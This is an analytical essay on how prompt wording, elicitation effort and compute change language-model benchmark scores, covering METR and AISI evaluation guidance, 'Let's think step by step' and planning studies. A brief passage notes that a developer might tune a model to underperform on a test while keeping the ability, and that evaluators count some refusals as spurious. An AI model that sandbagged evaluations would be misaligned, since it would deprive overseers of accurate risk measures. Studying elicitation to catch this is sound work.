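expected score = (share of users who write prompt 1 × score under prompt 1) + (share who write prompt 2 × score under prompt 2) + …

If three quarters of the planet model's users write prompts like the letter format and a quarter write prompts like the number format, the expected score is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%. A company that advertised 80% would mislead most of its customers, even if the model contained the right answer every time.

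Users also can't simply look for a better prompt, because they would have to know the right answers to recognise it, as Marcus and Davis pointed out about GPT-3 in 2020. An experimenter who knows the answer can keep rewording the question until the model gives it. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell when to stop rewording. Webson and Pavlick add that prompts in everyday language can lead lay users to believe that a model understands and follows their instructions when it doesn't, an illusion they consider potentially worse than having no instructions at all.

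A company can deal with part of the problem by putting every customer's question into one good template. But customers still word the questions themselves, and Sadrieh's results give little reason to expect one template to suit them all. A template can also stop working when the developer updates the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor observed with GPT-4.

The reliability argument is stronger the more scores vary across the prompts people really write. For the best recent models, they may not vary much. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5, and the garbled text that did lower its score contained far more errors than most people make. The argument is stronger for small open models, some of which lost many points to padding alone, and for uses where a single wrong answer has serious consequences, since an average loss of a point or two can include rare, unexpected failures.

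### What a score is supposed to measure

The other argument that avoids the question of understanding is about the tests. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. They need it because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly and compare it with the test result, and the same is true of the "reasoning" that a benchmark is meant to measure.

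Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that benchmarks for general abilities are finite, rather arbitrary collections presented as measures of something unlimited. They compare these benchmarks to the museum in the children's book that gave the paper its title. In the book, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, with rooms that include one for carrots and one for things found on a wall. Their two main examples are ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks that is supposed to measure general language understanding. They argue that the teams behind such benchmarks used whatever tasks were easily available instead of choosing tasks based on a theory of the ability.

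Raji and colleagues distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether a finding can be repeated. Their objection concerns validity, and would hold even if a model got the same score with every prompt. Prompt sensitivity adds a problem of reliability. Suppose that one model averages 70% across all reasonable formats and another averages 65%. Suppose also that each model's score varies between formats with a standard deviation of 7 points, independently of the other's. The gap between the two models in any one format then has an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of:

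√(7² + 7²) ≈ 9.9 points

If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the weaker model will score higher in about 31% of formats, so an evaluator who picks only one format has about that chance of ranking the models in the wrong order. Averaging over ten formats reduces the standard deviation to 9.9 / √10 ≈ 3.1 points and the chance of a wrong order to between 5% and 6%. Averaging makes the score steadier, but it doesn't correct for a poor selection of tasks.

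In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine how common such weaknesses are in 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. The co-authors include Raji and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, so the criticism doesn't come only from people who doubt what models can do. Just 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that they measured what they claimed to. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

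Bean and colleagues also note that human examinations seldom ask the same question in several ways, so a benchmark built from one has the same limitation. They recommend including reworded versions of the questions, since models are known to be sensitive to small variations in the prompt. They also recommend testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format, because 21.1% of the benchmarks demand structured output, which can be difficult in itself. Otherwise, a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong would lose marks for reasoning.

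The paper applies its advice to GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. According to the paper, the benchmark is generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but anyone who treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning needs to explain the connection. Rewording the questions would make the results more robust. Models have already scored significantly lower on a new set of similar problems, probably because some of the original problems were in their training data.

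The validity argument applies to low scores as well as high ones. If the choice between letters and numbers decides whether the planet model scores 40% or 80%, neither score on its own measures knowledge of astronomy, so sceptics can't cite the 40% as proof of ignorance.

### If the ability is real

Suppose a direct check showed that the planet model had always known the answers to the 160 questions it got right with the number format. Step 3 of the invariance argument would then be false for those questions, and step 4 would fail too. The reliability argument would still hold, because customers who use the letter format would still get the wrong answer 60% of the time. A ranking that another format can reverse would still be a poor guide to which model is better, and it would still take an argument to connect the score to whatever the benchmark is named after.

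None of these surviving conclusions implies that the model lacks the ability. A model that works only with one unusual wording is a bad product for most people, but it works for anyone who finds that wording.

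## Why do safety evaluators read it as unelicited ability?

Safety evaluators treat a model's success as stronger evidence about its ability than its failure. If a model solves a problem, and neither luck nor the prompt supplied the answer, it was able to solve it. A failure shows only that the model failed with that prompt, those tools and that much time. Gwern Branwen made the same point in his maxim from the GPT-3 dispute.

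The best score anyone has found is therefore a lower bound:

best score found so far ≤ best score any method could reach

In the invented planet test, the bound is 80%, minus a little for the luck of picking the higher of two scores. The 40% score doesn't change the bound, but it affects how much an evaluator should trust it. If replacing letters with numbers raises the score by 40 points, someone who has tried only two formats has little reason to think that either is the best available. A wide spread across prompts therefore suggests that the bound may be much too low.

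An ability that never comes out does no harm, so the argument also assumes that someone may draw it out later. Evaluators test a model for a limited time, but users and developers may keep looking for better methods for years. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, gives this as a reason for elicitation in its guidelines. People can retrain a stolen or openly released model, and the users of a popular model will try many approaches. METR adds that outside evaluators may suspect a developer of adjusting a model to fail a particular test while keeping the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes such cheating harder.

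### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known example of a large gain from a small change comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave arithmetic word problems to a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The model got 17.7% of the multi-step problems in MultiArith right when asked for the answer straight away, and 78.7% when the researchers started its reply with "Let's think step by step." On the harder GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

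The method used two prompts. After the first, the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then fed that reasoning back with a second prompt that asked for the final number. Neither prompt contained any arithmetic or solved examples. They also tried other phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Text added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7 |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
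| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

The single word "First" worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step", but the seven phrases that Kojima and colleagues classed as misleading or irrelevant all scored between 9.3% and 18.8%. An evaluator who had tried only those seven would have seen a fairly narrow spread and might have trusted an upper bound on the model's ability that was 60 points too low. A wide spread is still a warning, but evaluators can take reassurance from a narrow one only for the kinds of prompt that someone has tried.

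Not all of the reported gains were real. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But guessing should score about 50%, so the lower figure suggests the model was often not giving a usable answer. When the researchers changed the words that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. On MultiArith, the gain remained after the same change, with scores of 22.7% without the phrase and 79.3% with it.

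The phrase did little for small models, so it does not produce correct arithmetic in every model. Kojima and colleagues concluded that large models had untapped abilities that simple prompts could extract. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automatic search to find a longer version of the phrase, which raised the MultiArith score further, to 82.0%. The same model had already reached 93.0% in Kojima and colleagues' tests when the prompt included eight solved examples that showed the reasoning.

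Experiences like this persuaded many researchers that models could usually do more than the first tests showed. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, write that prompting first unlocked nearly every major capability attributed to language models.

### Gains after training

Prompting is only one way to improve a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, also reviewed tools such as web browsers, programs that organise a model's work, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they asked how much extra training would have had the same effect:

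compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the computing power needed to train an unimproved model to the same score. For example, Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3's training used over 20 times as much computing power, so the gain was more than 20.

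Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Many more people can spend $5,000 than $50 million, which is why they worried that improvements could come from a wide range of actors and in unexpected ways.

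These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They relied on published results, often from the papers that introduced each method, and those papers probably favour benchmarks where the method does well. A gain of 20 on one benchmark is also much less useful than 20 times the training, which tends to improve a model at nearly everything. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of instruction-following, but none on many other language benchmarks.

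### When the trick became part of the model

Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into their models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, reports that every frontier model now reasons and that OpenAI lets users set the reasoning effort from none to maximum.

This has made the old phrase much less useful. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal benefits and made responses take 20% to 80% longer. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that step-by-step prompting helped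 mainly with mathematics and logic.

This history supports the evaluators' practical premise, since a method that began as a prompt is now available to everyone by default. But the 61-point gain on MultiArith is a poor guide to how much unelicited ability today's models have. The gain was exceptional even in 2022, and developers have already built most of it into their models.

### How evaluators sort failures

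An evaluator can't search for better methods forever, and METR's guidelines suggest where to stop. The goal is to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation, without having to do all of it. The evaluator first improves the model's prompts, tools and training on one set of tasks, then tests it on a held-out set. METR's *Resources* page suggests that a small, experienced team could do this within a month.

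The guidelines sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and the fix works on nearly all tasks. For example, a bug might cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- A trade-off has an easy fix that may cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of time, but one that checks less may make more mistakes.

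Habits such as refusing or giving up early count as spurious only if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct them. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among 6,390 test transcripts. METR also treats very uneven results on a single task as a possible sign of poor elicitation, for example when a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on successive runs.

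Evaluators must try to fix real failures during development, but they do not fix those that appear in the final test. They may repair a spurious failure and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success goes beyond the one-way inference. Suppose a model completes 70 of 100 tasks and refuses 12 others. Its score of 70 is a lower bound. Counting the refusals as successes gives an estimate of 82, which could be too high because the model might have failed some of those 12 even if it had tried. METR acknowledges that wrongly calling failures spurious would overstate a model's ability. It describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses, because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the categories work as expected.

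Elicitation experiments are often inconsistent and hard to compare, so the AI Security Institute's 2025 protocol provides a checklist for them. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis in advance, run a pilot study and keep test answers out of the material used to improve the model. They report failed methods as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. They also consider who might misuse the model, because a skilled group with plenty of computing power can use methods that a lone beginner can't. The same model may therefore pose different risks depending on who uses it.

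### A larger compute allowance

Evaluators also limit how long a model may work, usually by capping the total number of tokens it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this limit far above the usual level for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They also let the models submit new answers repeatedly and had them summarise their earlier work when it grew too long. The table shows the average gain beyond the usual limit, or beyond the top of the usual range.

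| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit tested (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
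| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains were large but varied widely between models. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems, so each was worth 8.3 points. Gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual limits were already generous. On HealthBench, however, the models hardly improved even with a budget hundreds of times larger than usual.

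The effect was much bigger in AISI's tests of hacking skills. *More compute, more capability* measures these skills by the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14 for the strongest models. Another test simulated an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI concludes that if a score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

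These are best-case results. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to a task, and one correct answer earned full credit on every benchmark except HealthBench, where they kept the highest partial score. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain beyond the usual limit was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker gets similar feedback because an attack either works or doesn't, but someone asking an expert question usually gets no such feedback and would have to choose among the model's answers. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

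A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one. McFadyen and colleagues note that it can mean the model has reached its limit, or that the test kept the model from using the extra tokens well. Scores on HealthBench might therefore have reached a real ceiling, or a different method might raise them.

### What "able" means

All of this assumes that a model can have an ability it isn't showing. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* defines capability in a way that allows for this. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. "Trying" here means that the model's output is best explained as directed at the task, not that the model wants anything. More exactly, there must be some set of conditions, including the prompt and settings, under which the model reliably succeeds across many questions when it tries.

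A model's refusal to write a phishing email therefore doesn't show that it can't write one. Harding and Sharadin also use the definition to separate two effects of prompting. Solved examples can get a model to attempt the intended task rather than another, while step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

Now take a prompt that produces the right result once in every thousand runs. This isn't reliable success, so by their definition the model lacks the capability, at least with that prompt. They illustrate the point with a program that picks every token at random. It will occasionally produce a correct answer to anything, but nobody would say that it can do mathematics. Still, someone who can recognise a correct result can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs is:

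1 − 0.999ⁿ

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 runs on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. If a success is a working attack on a computer network, a patient attacker can get one from a model too unreliable to count as having the capability. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and by accepting a lower standard of reliability for some harmful capabilities. But one success in a thousand isn't always a sign of skill, since a random guess opens a three-digit combination lock just as often.

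If one wording in a thousand works, and it succeeds nearly every time, the model does have the capability, even if almost no user would find that wording. The definition requires only that the model succeed under some set of conditions. In this case the definition is furthest from the sceptics' concern with ordinary prompts.

A prompt that contains the answer is a different problem, because it can be perfectly reliable. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly outputs 57. To find out whether it was adding, they suggest two checks:

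1. Change something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24. The output should change.
2. Change something that doesn't matter, such as replacing the plus sign with the word "plus". The output should stay the same.

The model fails the first check because it would still output 57. Its success therefore doesn't count as evidence that it can add.

The second check causes trouble for the cases in dispute. In the planet test, switching from numbers to letters changes many of the answers, even though the switch doesn't matter to the task. On a strict reading, the model wasn't trying to answer those questions even when it got them right, so the definition would rule out the hidden ability it was supposed to explain. One repair is to treat the number format as part of the conditions and vary only the rest of the prompt. If the model still chooses Mercury when the question is reworded,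 and switches to Mars when asked which planet takes the most time, its success looks genuine. A prompt that works only with its exact wording would still fail this looser check. Harding and Sharadin present the checks as just one possible test of trying.

### Can any result count against it?

Critics of the hidden-capacity reading can object that it is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can blame any failure on the prompt. They are right about the unlimited claim that some prompt would make the model succeed. One success would prove that claim, but failures cannot disprove it while untried prompts remain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

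Harding and Sharadin's definition has the same problem. By their account, a model lacks a capability if there are no conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Their testing procedure covers several sets of conditions, but no procedure can cover every possible set.

Failures can still make an ability less likely. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that the ability exists, and that each method would bring it out half the time if it did. After *n* independent failures, the probability that it exists is:

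1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

After seven failures this probability is 1 in 129, or less than 1%. But failures are rarely independent. The model could solve most of the MultiArith problems, yet someone who treated the seven misleading and irrelevant phrases as independent attempts would have been over 99% sure that it couldn't. The phrases probably all failed because none of them got the model to work through the steps. Seven small variations on a bad method may give little more evidence than one attempt.

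Evaluators can avoid the logical problem by limiting their claims to a stated amount of effort. For example, they could claim that no team of five with a month, $100,000 and today's tools will get the model above 60% on a held-out test. A second team could prove them wrong. METR's guidelines ask evaluators for a similar declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. METR (2026) also writes, in a note on measuring ability, that a plain score is enough if further spending hardly changes it, but otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

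The same limit can make a claim of hidden ability testable. An evaluator who suspects the 60% is too low can predict that a month of fine-tuning will raise it to 75%, and accept that the prediction was wrong if it doesn't. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring out a capability could measure how hard it is to elicit.

This reply answers the charge of unfalsifiability, but it has two weaknesses. First, a team's money and time don't measure its insight. Typing "First" costs nothing, yet a well-funded team that hadn't thought to ask for written reasoning could have signed an honest declaration and been wrong by about 60 points. Second, claims tied to a budget go out of date. AISI points out that falling prices will bring today's most expensive tests within reach of more people, so what a team can do with $100,000 this year is weak evidence of what it could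 do with the same money and the same model in three years.

The limited claim is also weaker than the original one. It describes what certain people can get out of a model, which is what a safety evaluator needs to know, but it leaves open whether the model can do more. Being unable to rule out a hidden ability is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Davidson and colleagues suggest handling this uncertainty with a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin before a model's measured ability reaches the dangerous level. The gains they collected offer some guidance on how large the buffer should be, but those gains come from models that hadn't yet been trained to reason.

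## Does a better prompt reveal an ability or supply it?

An evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt usually knows the right answers and can leak some of that knowledge to the model. The model may then get credit for work the evaluator did. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) compares such results to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

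Hans was a horse that amazed Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. He did well even when strangers asked the questions, so deliberate trickery seemed unlikely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans nearly always failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. People watching the hoof unknowingly relaxed slightly when the count reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop tapping when they did.

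### Kambhampati's three questions

Something similar can happen when a person notices a mistake in a model's answer and asks it to try again. Suppose a model picks its answer to the planet question at random and never repeats an answer. It has a 25% chance of choosing Mercury on the first attempt, a 50% chance within two attempts and a 100% chance within four. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" after each wrong answer and stops after the right one will see a perfect score from random guesses.

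Kambhampati asks three questions about any claim that follow-up prompts improved a model's answers:

1. Does a person or a program write the follow-ups?
2. Who certifies that the final answer is right?
3. Do the follow-ups add knowledge of the problem, or do they only urge the model to try again?

He would rather have a program check each answer against the rules of the task, report any errors to the model and certify the final answer. The credit then clearly belongs to both the model and the checker. Even just telling the model whether its answer is right or wrong can help a lot, as it did in McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam.

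In an earlier version of the article, published by Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati made the charge against step-by-step prompting in general. It applies when a person coaches a model through one problem at a time, but not to Kojima and colleagues' tests of "Let's think step by step", which used the same words for every problem. Choosing the best of several phrases does inflate the score slightly. If 16 phrases all had a true accuracy of 40% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 46% on 200 questions through luck alone. Testing the chosen phrase on a held-out set of questions removes this bias.

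A prompt that stays the same for every question can still give the model a method for solving them. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested, mostly on planning problems, how much of the improvement from better prompts comes from this kind of help.

### Stacking blocks

In Blocksworld, a standard planning test, the solver has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. A program checks every move, so a plan that only sounds right fails. GPT-4 solved about 30% of these problems. When Kambhampati's group gave the objects and actions unrelated names, its success rate collapsed, although new names make no difference to a conventional planning program. Kambhampati concluded that GPT-4 was piecing together plans from its training text rather than working them out.

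In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tried to teach models a method through the prompt. In their simplest problems, every block starts unstacked and the goal is to stack them all in a given order. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. The solved examples in the prompt used two or three blocks, while the test problems used up to 20. The table shows the percentage of 261 such problems each model solved.

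| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples of varied problems, moves only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Examples that justify each move | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Examples with a method for any arrangement | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Single-stack examples, moves only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Single-stack examples with a method for single stacks | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

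The paper's figures don't quite support its conclusion that worked reasoning helps only when the examples closely match the problem. GPT-4 did almost as well with the general method, which covers any arrangement, as with the narrow one, and Claude did better with the general one. Similar examples alone did little for GPT-4, which solved only 8.8% of the problems after seeing single-stack examples without a method. The large gains came from the written method, which is knowledge of the problem in Kambhampati's sense.

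The better evidence for his view is that accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Someone who has learned to stack three blocks in order can stack 15. But occasional mistakes would also make accuracy drop as stacks grow. A model that places each block correctly 95% of the time would get two in a row right 90% of the time, but 19 in a row only 38% of the time.

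Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation with arithmetic. They built long expressions from single-digit sums and found that accuracy fell as the expressions grew. They then gave five models all 118 possible single steps, and every model got every step right. They concluded that the models failed on long expressions because they had not learned the procedure, not because they could not carry out its steps. The single-step results rule out mistakes in the sums, but a model working through a long expression could still slip when finding the next step or copying the rest.

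Two other tasks in the same paper suggest the opposite. In one, GPT-4-Turbo had to work out whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it. In the other, it had to join the last letters of the words in a list.

| Prompt | Coin flips (%) | Last letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 56.4 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7 | 52.5 |
| Examples with correct reasoning | 98.9 | 51.1 |
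| Examples with incorrect reasoning | 96.8 | 48.2 |

Here the examples can't have taught the model much, since incorrect ones worked nearly as well as correct ones and the general phrase worked with no examples. With the correct examples, accuracy on coin flips stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. So it seems GPT-4-Turbo could already follow a coin through a series of flips and only needed prompting to write out the steps, whereas in Blocksworld the same prompting did almost nothing and giving it a method helped a lot.

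### Examples from the wrong task

The group's other main study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), tested ReAct, a popular way of prompting models that act in an environment. A ReAct prompt contains solved examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions, and the model continues in the same style. The study used online shopping tasks and AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, with models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, as well as Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 8B.

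AlfWorld has six kinds of task, such as putting an object somewhere or heating it. ReAct normally supplies two solved examples of the same kind as the task at hand. An earlier version of the study, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, gives success rates for four models when the examples changed:

| Model | Usual examples (%) | Thoughts replaced by a platitude (%) | One example of another task (%) | Both examples of another task (%) |
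|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 41.0 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 36.6 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 6.6 |

In the second column of results, general encouragement to work step by step replaced the examples' thoughts about the task. The three OpenAI models did about as well or better with it, so those thoughts were probably not what helped them. Claude lost 27 points, too large a drop to attribute to chance even though it attempted only 60 tasks.

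All four models failed almost completely when neither example matched the task. The researchers conclude that the models were imitating the examples rather than reasoning. But some of the failures may have happened because the models did not know which commands the game accepts. The basic prompt introduces the examples with little more than a sentence, so a model may have to learn the commands from the examples. A model that has to heat something after seeing only examples of putting things down may not know what to type.

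But that can't explain another of their results. They asked GPT-3.5-Instruct to put two objects in a place after showing it how to put one there. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though it had already seen every command it needed. This is the clearest case in either paper of a model that could repeat an example but not extend it.

### What later models do

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks* (Goh, Kos and Goel, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and GPT-5 do so well on Blocksworld that researchers need harder planning tests. But when random strings of letters and digits replaced the usual names, o1 solved only 31.5% of the problems when prompted with a plain description of the rules.

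Goh and colleagues then rewrote the rules in a structured form that gave each action's goal, the conditions that must hold and the way to carry it out. With this prompt, o1 solved 97.3% of the renamed problems. The prompt also contained one solved example, though the researchers found that adding an example to a plain description made results worse. They had also rewritten the program that reads the answers so that it no longer counted stray words and symbols as mistakes. If the 31.5% came from stricter marking, the gain from the new prompt is smaller than it appears.

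The new prompt clearly contained knowledge of the problem, but no plans apart from the one solved example. The random names come from PlanBench, a public benchmark from 2023, so o1's training text may have included some plans that use them. But o1 could have drawn on those plans with the plain description too, so they don't easily explain why the new prompt worked so much better. The structured rules may have made the task clearer or given o1 a better way to break it up. Either way, o1 was probably planning when it solved nearly all of the problems. The gains held for OpenAI's flagship models but not for versions specialised for one field or for speed.

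### Examples with random answers

One way to test whether solved examples in a prompt teach a model to match answers to questions is to replace their answers with random ones. Sewon Min and colleagues did this in 2022 with 12 models, including GPT-3, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. A prompt with random answers still shows what the questions look like, which answers are allowed and how to format them. But it can't show which answer belongs to which question, so the models must already have been able to match them.

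Later work limited the finding. When Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples in 2023, large models tended to follow the reversed labels, while small ones mostly ignored them. Large models can evidently learn from the answers in a prompt, even if they often don't need to.

More recently, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tried random labels on base versions of Llama 3.1. The results varied between four datasets:

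- When the model judged answers to the GSM8K arithmetic problems, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points over a zero-shot prompt.
- On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four such examples raised it by about 13 points.
- On a dataset called Alpaca, a single example with a random label did almost as well as several with correct labels.
- On a dataset called Gender, random labels made the model much less accurate than it was with no examples.

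Shrivastava and colleagues found that where examples with random labels helped, they closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between a zero-shot prompt and one with many correct examples. Correct labels accounted for the rest. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 51% with the zero-shot prompt, stopped rising at about 61% with random labels, and reached about 68% with correct ones. Roughly 10 of the 17 points gained therefore came from showing the model the task, and 7 came from correct labels.

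These proportions suggest that the same prompt can partly reveal an ability and partly supply it, so asking which of the two its examples do is often too simple. Shrivastava and colleagues saw a similar division in training. Fine-tuning on much larger sets of correct labels added about another 10 points, which they attributed to the model learning something new.

### Counting bits

Fine-tuning makes it possible to measure how much of an ability came from the examples. A few examples should be enough to show a model what to do if it already has the ability, but teaching it the ability should take many more.

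The measurement starts with the model's loss on a question:

loss = −log₂ P(right answer)

A model's loss on a question is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's probabilities. If the model assigns equal probability to four options, each gets 0.25, so its loss is 2 bits. If it gives the right option a probability of 0.87, its loss is 0.2 bits.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up these losses during training. Excess description length, or EDL, is defined as

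EDL = Σ (loss on an example before the model trains on it − final test loss)

where the sum runs over all the training examples, and the final test loss is the finished model's average loss on held-out questions.

They explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, and the better the model predicts an answer, the fewer bits she needs. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice. EDL is the length of her message minus the bits she would need to send answers to the same number of new questions using the trained model. It therefore measures the information from the training answers that helps the model with questions it hasn't seen.

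Now take two models that train on 100 four-option questions. Both start with a loss of 2 bits and finish with a loss of 0.2. The first model needs only one example. Its loss is 2 bits on that example and 0.2 on each of the other 99, so its EDL is:

(2 − 0.2) + 99 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 1.8 bits

The second model's loss falls evenly throughout training. It starts 1.8 bits above its final value and ends level with it, so it is 0.9 bits above on average:

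100 × 0.9 = 90 bits

The two models have the same test loss after training, so testing them at that point would show no difference. But the second gained 50 times as much information from its training examples. The first looks like a model that already had the relevant knowledge and had to learn what the evaluator wanted.

Just 1.8 bits can change a model so much because they can select among things it can already do. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct responses. A model that could give any of them needs only one example to pick the kind that is wanted, and that example doesn't teach it addition.

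EDL per example also changes differently in the two cases as the training set grows. If the first model trained on only 10 examples, its EDL would still be 1.8 bits, or 0.18 per example. With 100 examples, that falls to 0.018. The second model would still have a loss of about 1.8 bits after 10 examples, so its EDL would be only about 0.1 bits per example, compared with 0.9 after 100. Donoway and colleagues expect that, in general, EDL per example falls from the start when training brings out an existing ability and can rise for a while when training teaches a new one.

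The rise occurs because many abilities have several parts, and examples of one part help little without examples of the others. If a task depends on ten separate facts and each training example shows one of them at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to see all ten.

### How little training is enough?

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny share of the billions in a typical model.

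One hundred parameters of 32 bits each can store at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. A new skill in mathematics or reading seems unlikely to fit in that space. But "up to half" describes the best cases, and part of the gap may come from base models not answering in the expected form. A small change that got Pecher and colleagues' base Llama model to judge films instead of describing them would have raised its score a lot without teaching it anything about reviews.

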